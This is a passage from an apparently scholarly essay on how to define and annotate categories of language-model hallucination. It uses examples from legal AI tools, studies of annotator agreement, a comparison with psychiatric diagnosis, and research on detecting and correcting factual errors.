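One error that Magesh and colleagues found shows how much a single label can leave out. Westlaw's tool wrote that a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure states that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", but the rule contains no such paragraph. The deadlines apply to complaints about whether a debt survives bankruptcy, and if they were jurisdictional, a court would have no power to hear a late complaint.

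The researchers discuss this answer under the heading "Fabrications" and describe the statement as made up, but they add in parentheses that the error seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy court case that the tool had retrieved. That case is probably no longer valid, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that similar deadlines are not jurisdictional. *Kontrick* concerned only a related provision, which is presumably why the researchers call the tool's claim "unlikely" to be true instead of false.

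Under rule 1, the tool's sentence contains two claims:

| Question | "A paragraph of Rule 4007 states this" | "The deadlines are jurisdictional" |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything named or cited exist? | No, so fabrication | Yes |
| Does the cited source support the claim? | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the only authority given is the missing paragraph |
| Does the claim misreport supplied text? | Cannot be determined without the passages | Probably not, if the 1996 case treated the deadlines as jurisdictional |
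| Was the claim true earlier? | Probably not, though old versions of the rule would settle it | Cannot be determined without a further rule |

"Fabrication" is therefore the right label for the first claim, but it may not be the only one. If the model received a passage in which the 1996 court interpreted Rule 4007, it presented the court's interpretation as the rule's wording, which is also context misreading. If the passage misquoted the rule, the model copied that error.

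The first claim also shows why rule 3 has to be specific down to the paragraph. Without that detail, two annotators who agree about all the facts could choose different labels. One could treat Rule 4007 as the cited source, which exists but doesn't support the claim, and choose misgrounding. The other could treat the paragraph as the cited source and choose fabrication.

For the second claim, annotators could disagree about what "true earlier" means in law. One lawyer might say that the deadlines were jurisdictional in that court in 1996. Another might reply that the claim was never true, because the Supreme Court in *Kontrick* explained what such rules had always meant. The rules would need another sentence for legal claims, perhaps saying that a claim counts as once true only if a court with binding authority had accepted it. The undue burden standard for abortion restrictions would easily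 pass this test, but a claim supported only by a single bankruptcy court's opinion would not.

#### When annotators need the retrieved passages

Only rule 5 requires annotators to know what text the model was given. They can use public records to check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim used to be true. But they can't see which passages the legal tools gave the model.

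Sometimes annotators can judge an error from the whole document, without knowing which passage the model had. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. No passage from that opinion could support the attribution to Wilgarten.

In other cases, the label depends on which passages the model received. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised sleeping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The opinion describes the law before ruling on it. If the model received only the description, it reported it accurately, but if it also received the ruling, it left out the most important part. Misgrounding applies either way, but annotators need the passages to decide whether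 context misreading applies.

Annotators may also need the list of retrieved documents to find an error's origin. In an answer about which disputes a court of equity can decide, Westlaw's tool stated an exception without citing a source. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. An annotator who saw only the answer would probably record "other error", because nothing in it shows that the exception came from an older rule. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases marked as overruled. This would hide the origin of the claims most likely to be outdated.

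### One forced label or several judgements

Forcing annotators to choose one label can create disagreement between people who hold the same view. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this "forced choice" with letting people select every reasonable option. They describe the labels that researchers observe for one item as:

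O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of people who would accept each set of options after careful thought, E adds mistakes, and F describes how people pick one option from the set they accept. O is the resulting distribution of single labels.

Suppose every annotator correctly thinks that both "misgrounding" and "outdated fact" fit Lexis+ AI's answer about abortion law. If each must pick one label and does so at random, two annotators will agree only half the time. But the labels would look the same if half the annotators accepted only "misgrounding" and the other half only "outdated fact". A convention that led 90% of annotators to pick "misgrounding" would raise agreement to 82% without changing anyone's opinion of the answer.

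Guerdan and colleagues also show that forced labels can mislead researchers choosing a model as a judge. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text, and the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own method, which allows for several reasonable answers. Toxicity is more subjective than most factual errors, so the effect could be smaller for error types.

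Separate yes-or-no judgements would let annotators record both labels for the abortion answer. A team that needs one label per error could still rank the labels afterwards, and readers who preferred a different ranking could recalculate the results. This is an advantage over DSM-III's ranking of disorders, which removed the lower-ranked diagnosis from the record.

More judgements also create more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree 90% of the time on each of four questions, and their disagreements are independent, all four answers will match for only 66% of claims. Reporting agreement for each question, along with how often each answer occurred, would be better than requiring all the answers to match.

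Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always improve agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares overall ratings with checklists of separate criteria. On one task, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's judgements and people's was 0.536 with an overall rating but 0.167 with a checklist. One suggested reason is that the checklist score was the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers, which gave minor and major criteria the same weight.

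*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) reports a similar problem with judging an answer claim by claim. When a source only partly supported an answer, four models were 14.5 to 33 percentage points more accurate if they judged the whole answer. On another dataset, claim-by-claim judging was at least as accurate for every model. Both papers tested models, and both needed an overall verdict at the end. The rules above avoid that step unless a team wants a single label, but annotators who follow them could still miss errors that appear only when several claims are read together.

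### Experiments that changed the procedure

The clearest evidence on written criteria comes from Valjakka and colleagues, who gave model judges two sets of instructions for the same 900 answers. The first set applied their faithfulness criterion, and the second applied factual correctness, which allows true details that the reference lacks. The human labels were also based on factual correctness.

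| Judge | Kappa with human labels, first instructions | Kappa with human labels, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

The ranges cover answers from three models. The researchers then tested GPT-5-mini with short and structured versions of both standards. Changing the standard improved agreement in both formats, but adding structure made no detectable difference. This test separates the effect of the criteria from that of other changes, which the psychiatric comparisons could not do.

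The experiment shows how large criterion variance can be when two judges use "hallucination" for different things. It doesn't show that the human annotators' standard is better, because agreement was almost bound to rise when the judges adopted it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, apparently because it already interpreted the first instructions much like the second. Llama-3-8B, a small model, agreed less with people under the second instructions on two of the three sets of answers. The experiment covers only detection.

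#### Rewriting instead of marking

Annotators can instead correct the answer. For *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 people to rewrite the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM, whose original annotators had marked spans. Four people rewrote each answer, two checking facts with Google and two with GPT-4o. The word processor tracked their edits, and the researchers counted deleted text as erroneous.

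| Share of annotators who had to agree | Average amount of text identified by marking spans | Average amount identified by rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 tokens | 269 tokens |
| 75% | 87 tokens | 226 tokens |
| 100% | 30 tokens | 157 tokens |

The researchers divided the text into small units called tokens. Average agreement per token was 0.756 when annotators rewrote the answer and 0.462 when they marked spans. Rewriting probably makes people look more closely, because they have to deal with every false part to produce a correct answer. It also avoids disputes over whether to mark a percent sign along with the number before it.

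The size of the difference is much less certain. The two groups were made up of different people using different search tools, and the original annotators could consult only Wikipedia. Up to six people marked each answer, while four rewrote it, and unanimity is easier to reach among four. The agreement figures don't correct for chance, and 0.462 is below the minimum of 0.5 that people would get by marking text at random at the same rate. This may be because the calculation for span marking left out text that nobody had marked. If so, the two figures aren't comparable.

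Deletions can also exaggerate the number of errors. In the researchers' example, a model wrote that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The person rewriting the text changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. But *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deleted sentence was irrelevant after the correction, not a second factual error.

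Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to classify the errors. Asking annotators to rewrite the incorrect sentences could help classify errors by showing which correction each person chose, but it wouldn't make them choose the same one. If a sentence says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903, one annotator could change "Chemistry" to "Physics" and another could change the year to 1911.

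The choice of search tool made no significant difference, but participants from outside computer science deleted significantly more text (about 25%) than those in the field. The researchers suggest that many of the participants from outside the field had studied humanities, which suited questions about history and art. Annotators with the same instructions and tools may therefore still notice different errors.

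#### Fewer categories and clearer definitions

Several studies compare fine and coarse categories on the same items, though not for the four categories here. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three professional lexicographers chose dictionary meanings for words in 363 items. All three chose the same narrow meaning 35.5% of the time, and merging similar meanings raised this to 63%. But merging reduced the average number of options from 7.7 to 4.2 and raised chance agreement between two people from 21% to 37%, so part of the improvement was due to chance.

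*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) found a similar pattern when models classified failures by AI agents. Three models' agreement with the answer key (kappa) was 0.31 to 0.33 on 20 narrow labels and 0.63 to 0.74 on broad areas. The models had discussed their labels first, so they weren't independent annotators. In both studies, merging labels hides a distinction that people or models found difficult, without helping anyone make it.

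Clearer definitions might raise agreement without losing the distinction. *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (2025) compares four taxonomies of grammatical errors by how well three annotators agreed when using them. Two of the taxonomies had noticeably higher kappas, which the paper attributes to clearer categories. A similar comparison of schemes for factual errors would be useful, especially if it also recorded which distinctions each scheme dropped.

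Teams often revise their definitions during a pilot study. For *AraHalluEval* (2025), an evaluation of Arabic models, the researchers reworded definitions and added counterexamples for borderline cases in response to annotators' feedback. Pagnoni and colleagues switched from rating whole summaries to labelling sentences after their pilot. To measure whether such changes help, a team would need new annotators to label the same items with the old and new instructions.

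### Recording ambiguity

Strict rules can raise agreement by making annotators ignore what they know. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines hallucination to include claims without a source. It uses automated measures to compare a doctor's answers to medical questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The doctor, who told the researchers he would cite "med school" if he had to name a source, scored 0 for references to evidence. The model scored 1.78, so the doctor's answers appeared less grounded.

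A rule that counts every uncited claim as ungrounded would be easy to apply consistently, but it would penalise a model for making claims without citations, as doctors normally do when they talk. Under rule 4 above, the source question doesn't apply to an uncited claim, so the lack of a citation isn't an error. Other cases are harder to settle with a yes-or-no rule, because annotators can't use it to record how useful a citation is. For example, Magesh and colleagues code a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although they acknowledge that it can still help a lawyer begin their research.

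Some sentences also have two correct readings. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The news article doesn't support the summary if this phrase means that Trump commented on both subjects, but the summary is faithful if Brexit is a separate topic from his comments. A rule that always chose one reading would make annotators agree, but it would hide the ambiguity.

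The best reply to this objection is to record such cases as ambiguous. Ding and colleagues keep every plausible label when a sentence has several readings, and Koupaee and colleagues propose identifying ambiguous summaries before judging whether the rest are faithful. Both approaches preserve more information than a majority vote. They also define ambiguity by the sentence's possible readings. In FaithBench, the label "questionable" depends on an annotator's guess about whether other people would disagree, which Ding and colleagues criticise as too subjective to apply consistently.

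A leftover category can itself cause disagreement. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, with a kappa of 0.378. The three largest groups of disagreements all involved a category for posts that fitted nowhere else. Kappa was 0.514 among the 513 posts that both people put in main categories. "Other error" and "cannot be determined" could have the same effect, particularly if annotators use them to avoid difficult decisions.

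Rule 8 is meant to limit this by requiring a note about the missing evidence. The notes "retrieved passage unavailable" and "the sentence has two readings" describe different problems, so a study should count them separately. Finding the missing passages could settle the Rule 4007 example, but rereading the article won't resolve the ambiguity in the sentence about Trump.

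## Whether the categories respond differently to detection and correction

Better rules could help annotators agree on which errors are fabrications and which are context misreadings, but agreement wouldn't show that the errors in a category have anything important in common. Psychiatrists have argued about the same problem for more than fifty years.

### Psychiatry's tests of a diagnosis

*Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis is valid. Kenneth Kendler expanded the list in 1980. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) includes response to treatment among his additions. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts for model errors.

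| Test | What psychiatrists look for | Possible counterpart for model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Symptoms that regularly occur together | Features that errors in the category regularly share |
| Laboratory study | Shared results in psychological tests, scans or post-mortems | A shared pattern in the model's internal activity |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Criteria that keep out patients with a different illness | Rules that keep out other kinds of error |
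| Follow-up | A similar course over time | Similar results when someone asks the model again |
| Family study | The same disorder in close relatives | The same errors in models with similar training |
| Response to treatment | Improvement with the same treatment | Correction by the same method |

The psychiatrists Robins and Guze applied their tests to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good outlook from those with a poor one, and Robins and Guze concluded that the patients with a good outlook had a different illness rather than mild schizophrenia.

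The committee behind DSM-III knew its categories needed this kind of support. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) explains that the committee had too little evidence to validate them, so it concentrated on reliability and hoped validity would follow. It mostly didn't. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) reviews the tests of validity. Patients with the same diagnosis often had quite different symptoms, and many met the criteria for several disorders. Relatives of patients had higher rates of the same disorder but also of others. Treatment didn't separate the categories well either, since one common class of antidepressants helps with many different conditions and antipsychotic drugs can also stabilise mood.

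Major depression shows how varied one category can be. A patient needs at least five of nine listed symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms, and Montero-Espinoza cites a count of 227 qualifying combinations. Laboratory tests have not helped to sort these patients. According to *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* (Nesse and Stein, 2012), no laboratory or imaging marker could confirm any of the main DSM disorders, apart from neurological ones such as Huntington's disease.

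This criticism has two good replies. Rodríguez Puente points out that nobody systematically applied Robins and Guze's method when developing DSM-III, so it isn't very surprising that many of its categories later failed the tests. Nesse and Stein add that other branches of medicine also use categories with several causes and blurred boundaries. A diagnosis can be worth making even if the patients who receive it don't all have the same underlying disease.

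Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, call a category valid only if it has a natural boundary. If psychiatrists define a disorder by its symptoms, there should be a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few patients fall between it and its neighbours. If psychiatrists define it by something more basic, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, that feature should clearly distinguish it from similar conditions.

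A category is useful if a clinician can learn something important from it about the likely course of an illness or which treatments will probably work. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may be very useful to a psychiatrist but of little help to a scientist studying the genetics of psychosis. Kendell and Jablensky thought many psychiatric diagnoses were useful but few had been shown to be valid, though they added that researchers had rarely done the studies needed to find out.

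They also criticised Robins and Guze for assuming that disorders are separate entities. A disorder that is more common among patients' relatives, for example, could be a distinct illness or one end of a continuous range. The dispute continues. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announces five papers on the manual's future, and Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that the plans leave validity unresolved.

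The tests of follow-up and treatment suggest a modest standard for categories of model error. A category is supported if its members respond alike to some detector or correction, and differently from other errors. Meeting this standard would show that the category is useful, because a developer who knew an error's category would know which detector or correction to try. It wouldn't prove that the errors share a cause.

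The difference in response also must not simply follow from how the categories are defined. Kendell and Jablensky note that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts patients' outcomes well largely because it already requires the illness to have lasted some time. Categories of model error can have the same weakness.

### Asking the same question in other words

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether the model ever answers correctly when they reword the question without adding hints. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model is confident, which in their study means that it doesn't express uncertainty.

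Suppose a model says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911, when the correct year is 1903. If the model gives 1903 when the question is reworded slightly, the original error is a "semantic illusion". If it confidently gives a wrong year every time, the error is a "confabulation". The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

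More exactly, let *c₀* be the original question and *V* the set of other versions. If the answer to *c₀* is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model answers at least one version in *V* correctly.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never answers correctly, but it expresses uncertainty at least once.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident wrong answer to *c₀* and to every version in *V*.

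Kim and colleagues applied this procedure to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA benchmarks. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI. They then combined these with three instructions, such as one asking for a concise answer without explanation, and five settings that control how the model chooses its words, which made 450 combinations per question. They also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away, and found that on average paraphrasing barely changed the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, for either kind of error.

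A team doesn't need all 30 paraphrases. Labels based on about ten agreed with those based on the full set with a kappa of around 0.8, and Kim and colleagues recommend ten as a default. This kappa is somewhat inflated because the ten paraphrases are among the 30. If only four of the 30 paraphrases produce a correct answer, a random ten will miss all four about 18% of the time, and the error will look like a confabulation.

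Trying more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts whatever the model says later. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the model's knowledge is inaccessible.

#### The effect of allowing "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues also repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows their labels for the incorrectly answered questions when they used ten paraphrases.

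| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

One additional instruction removed almost nine in ten of the confabulations. Most of them became expressions of uncertainty, so the models could often signal doubt about these questions when asked to. The number of confabulations therefore depends heavily on how researchers prompt the models.

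The boundary between confabulations and semantic illusions doesn't seem to fall in a zone of rarity either. For the median semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the variants correctly and Gemma 17%. The model therefore nearly always gets a typical semantic illusion wrong, and it got a confabulation wrong every time it was tested. A natural boundary would be more plausible if most questions had either no correct answers or a good number of them, but the low medians suggest that many have only a few.

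#### Fourteen methods on two kinds of error

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table gives averages for the methods that estimate a model's uncertainty.

| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
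| Errors missed, labels that allow "I don't know" | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels that allow "I don't know" | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detection results don't show a clear difference between the two kinds of hallucination. With the answer-only labels, the methods missed about a third of each, and the small difference between the two miss rates was far less than the variation among methods (the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points). The apparently worse result for confabulations, 50.4%, covers only the few that remained after the fourth instruction, and the methods varied even more on those.

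The correction results are much clearer. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations, with a standard deviation of only seven or eight points for each under the answer-only labels. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20% of those they detected. If rewording the question produces the right answer, a developer may be able to fix the error with a simple change to the prompt. If rewording never works, the model probably needs another source of information.

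It is less clear that these are two different kinds of error. A confabulation is by definition an error that no tested change of wording, instruction or setting corrected, so similar changes would probably work poorly on it too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to those paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing. This answers the charge of simple circularity, but the gap could still come from differences in difficulty. A question that a model sometimes answers correctly is easier for that model than one it always gets wrong, and almost any helpful method will correct more errors on easier questions.

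A method that worked better on confabulations would be stronger evidence, because difficulty alone couldn't easily explain it. But even the methods that supply outside knowledge, which should help most when the model lacks a fact, corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information may not have included the missing fact. Giving the model a passage known to contain the answer could test this.

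The correction results don't show a reversal, in which the category that is easier for one kind of method is harder for another, but the detection results come closer to one. Methods that read the model's internal activity detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while methods that looked for signs of doubt in the output did worst on confabulations. This pattern is harder to explain by some categories simply being more difficult than others. However, the comparison covers only four methods that read internal activity and two that look for doubt, and one method belongs to both groups.

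Kim and colleagues also report that the methods flag expressed uncertainty more readily than either kind of hallucination. They count this as a failure because an uncertain answer isn't a hallucination under their definition. That seems too harsh for the labels that allow "I don't know". Under those labels, 32% of questions fall in the uncertainty group, but 30 of those 32 percentage points were confabulations under the answer-only labels, meaning the model answered the original question confidently and wrongly. Most users would want a detector to flag such an answer, even if the model might have admitted doubt under another instruction.

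### How this division crosses the four categories

The categories fabrication and outdated fact describe what is wrong with an answer, while Kim and colleagues label errors by whether the model can give a better one. Two errors in the same category can therefore get different labels. The examples below are invented.

| Original answer | Semantic illusion if | Confabulation if |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union has 28 member states (outdated fact) | Another wording gets 27 | Every wording gets a confident wrong number |
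| An invented court case established a legal rule (fabrication) | Another wording gets the real case | Every wording gets a confident wrong case |
| Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1911 (other error) | Another wording gets 1903 | Every wording gets a confident wrong year |

A model trained entirely on text from before January 2020 would probably say the EU has 28 member states however someone asked. A model trained on both older and newer text might say 28 or 27 depending on the wording. Two annotators would correctly label 28 as an outdated fact in both cases, but correcting the first model requires newer information, while a better prompt may be enough for the second.

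The label also describes how a model answers a question across different wordings, rather than any single answer. A model could name an invented case in reply to one wording and a real but irrelevant case in reply to another. Kim and colleagues would call this one confabulation, while an annotator who checked the answers separately would record a fabrication and a different error. Annotators therefore cannot identify a semantic illusion from a saved answer alone. They need to run the same model again, which is a problem with commercial tools that change without notice.

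A team that has the model should be able to apply these labels quite consistently, because most of the work is mechanical. When Kim and colleagues changed the settings for word choice, Llama's answers were identical only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time. Someone still has to decide which answers are correct, which is easier for short factual questions than for a legal opinion.

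Many researchers seem to want to separate errors where a model lacks the relevant knowledge from errors where it misapplies that knowledge. Kim and colleagues asked 24 researchers who had published hallucination papers as first author which distinctions matter most, letting them choose several. Nineteen chose this one, while at most half chose the type of error. The sample is small, but these researchers have worked with the existing categories more than most people have.

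The study can't show whether the four categories themselves respond differently to correction. Kim and colleagues gave the models no documents and asked for short answers without citations, so context misreading and misgrounding didn't arise. When looking for semantic illusions, they also left out questions that needed facts from after a model's training, which limits what the results can show about outdated facts.

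A researcher could extend the same procedure to misreadings of supplied text, such as when Westlaw's tool attributed a company's announcement about Second Life to a court. The researcher could give a model the same passage and ask about it in ten different ways. If some wordings produced the correct attribution, the model could evidently use the passage, and the misreading would resemble a semantic illusion. If none did, rewording would be a poor remedy, and the researcher might try highlighting the sentence that names the speaker.

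### A detector that misses contradictions

A detector's design can also make it much better at finding some categories of error than others. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, tested a detector on question answering and news summaries from RAGTruth, which labels errors as either conflicts with the supplied text or baseless additions to it. The table shows the percentage of erroneous text, measured in characters, that the detector found.

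| Error type | Question answering | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | None in the test data | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |

The gap varied more by task than the combined figures suggest. About 71% of the baseless text came from question answering, where the detector did especially well. In summaries, it still found about 49% of baseless text but only 17% of conflicting text. In a small manual check of single words, the detector misjudged 32 of the 41 that conflicted with the source, but only 12 of the 71 baseless ones.

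The detector's method probably explains this. It hides one word of the answer at a time and looks for a word in the source text that would fit the gap, by comparing numerical representations of the gap and of each source word. The closest match gives a confidence score, and if the score is below 0.68, the detector flags the hidden word as an error.

The detector works well when the model has added something unrelated to the source, because nothing in the source matches it. A conflict usually does have a close match, since the model has written about the same subject and changed a detail. In one of Yamada and Arase's examples, the source said that a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, and the model wrote that it had "urged" them. The detector linked "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.787, so it found the right evidence but accepted the wrong word. It can sometimes catch a conflict,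 as when a model changed "four to fifteen employees" to "twenty or more" and "twenty" scored only 0.471.

Yamada and Arase also think that similarity to the source explains the missed conflicts. If so, the gap reflects a difference between two kinds of text, and the model need not have produced them by different processes. If a person made two changes to a correct summary for the same reason, reversing one statement and adding an unrelated one, the detector would probably miss the reversal and find the addition. A detector built to look for contradictions might do the opposite.

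The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Only about 41% of the text that the detector flagged in question answering, and 43% in summaries, had an error label. Some of the rest may contain real errors, because Yu and colleagues later found many that RAGTruth's original annotators had missed. If those annotators missed one type more often than the other, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one between 16% and 76%, though it would take a lot of relabelling to remove it.

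The distinction between conflicts and additions is therefore useful for anyone choosing a detector. A newsroom that relied on this one would need a separate check for changed numbers and reversed positions. But the result offers less support for the four categories, because one of them, context misreading, can include both conflicts and additions. Under the rules suggested earlier, an annotator records context misreading if a claim contradicts the supplied text or attributes something to it that isn't there. The detector would often miss the contradictions but catch the false attributions.

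### Whether newer information corrects outdated facts

Outdated facts seem the most likely of the four categories to have a specific remedy, which is to give the model a current document. If a model says that the European Union has 28 member states because its training ended before the United Kingdom left, a current document should supply the correct number. The same remedy helps much less with context misreading, because the model already had the text and misreported it. This difference is real and useful to a developer, but it follows almost entirely from how the categories are defined, much as a long illness follows from DSM-IV's definition of schizophrenia.

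Comparing outdated facts with fabrications would be more informative, because a model can produce either from memory. Search may correct outdated facts more easily. It can find a newer fact if someone has published it, but when a question is about something fictional, the correct answer is that it doesn't exist, and a search is unlikely to find a document stating that. To avoid its error about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, for example, Lexis+ AI would have had to treat the lack of a match as evidence that no such judge existed.

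Other fabrications should be easy to correct with a search. If a model invents a case to support a legal rule that a real case established, a document about the real case contains the correct citation. New text may therefore correct some fabrications, while others may require the model to recognise that there is nothing to find. A developer can't tell which remedy to use from the label "fabrication" alone.

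*When Benchmarks Age* found that supplied passages can also introduce outdated facts. An experiment would therefore have to separate current passages from old ones. Otherwise, retrieval might seem to have little effect on outdated facts even though it corrected some and introduced others.

Rewording alone corrected some errors in Kim and colleagues' results, so researchers would also need to ask each question again without new information, and then with an irrelevant passage of similar length. They could then give the model a current passage that contains the answer, or a search result showing that what it described doesn't exist. They would also need to match the fabrications and outdated facts for difficulty, perhaps by how often the model answers correctly when the question is reworded. Otherwise, a higher correction rate for outdated facts might only mean that those questions were easier.

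## Whether the categories have different causes inside the model

Even if a search corrected outdated facts more often than fabrications, models might still produce both errors in the same way. Researchers have to examine what happens inside a model to find out. No published experiment appears to compare all four categories this way, but several study something relevant to a single category, such as how models handle unfamiliar names or use a supplied document.

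### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect errors, using activations from answers already marked right or wrong, and then test on new answers. They often report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

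A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that this information helps produce them. If most of the wrong answers in a dataset were about sport, a probe could predict errors well just by detecting questions about sport.

In an intervention, researchers change some of a model's activations while it is running and see whether its answer changes. They can suppress the activations, amplify them or replace them with activations from another run. If the answer changes, and similar changes to randomly chosen activations have no such effect, the chosen activations probably influence the answer. Only interventions test causes directly, but even they can mislead. A very large change can disrupt a model in ways that never happen in normal use. A change can also correct an error by compensating for its cause rather than reversing it.

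### Errors despite having the right answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by two internal properties of the model. One is whether the right answer is in its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. The other is how certain the model is of its wrong answer.

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
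| Doesn't have it stored | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested three fairly small open models on factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions benchmarks. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six responses were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong, and they left out the few questions in between. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B was right every time on 66% of questions and wrong every time on 31%.

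They then looked for errors the models made despite having the knowledge, by asking the known questions again after different introductions, such as an instruction to be accurate, a message in the style of a hesitant user, or a story about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The models got about 4 to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox".

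#### The steering test

To check that these groups were really different, Simhi and colleagues used an intervention called steering. They averaged a model's activations over correct answers (F) and over wrong ones (H), then added the difference to the activations for a new question (E):

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers applied the change to 48 of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the text to another. Steering adds no new facts, so they expected it to help mainly when the model already had the right answer. The table shows the percentage of wrong TriviaQA answers that steering corrected, and the ranges cover four kinds of introduction.

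| Model | Right answer not stored | Right answer stored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

Steering worked about two to four times as often when the model had the right answer. This is evidence for the distinction, but it has a weakness similar to the one in Kim and colleagues' comparison of semantic illusions and confabulations. In the "stored" group, the model had just answered correctly six times out of six and gave a wrong answer only after a new introduction. Steering may have just undone the effect of the introduction, which would be easier than correcting the answer to a question the model always gets wrong. Steering also failed on about four-fifths of the errors in this group.

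The difference would matter less in practice than the table suggests, because errors despite knowledge were uncommon. With the most natural introductions, they made up about a tenth of Llama's errors on TriviaQA. If steering worked at the published rates on all of Llama's errors, it would correct about 6% of them, and nearly three-quarters of those corrections would produce answers that the model supposedly didn't have.

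The "not stored" group probably also includes some facts that the model has stored. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it. They collected six answers to a single wording of each question, so many of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions would probably count as missing knowledge in *HACK*.

#### Certainty and labels

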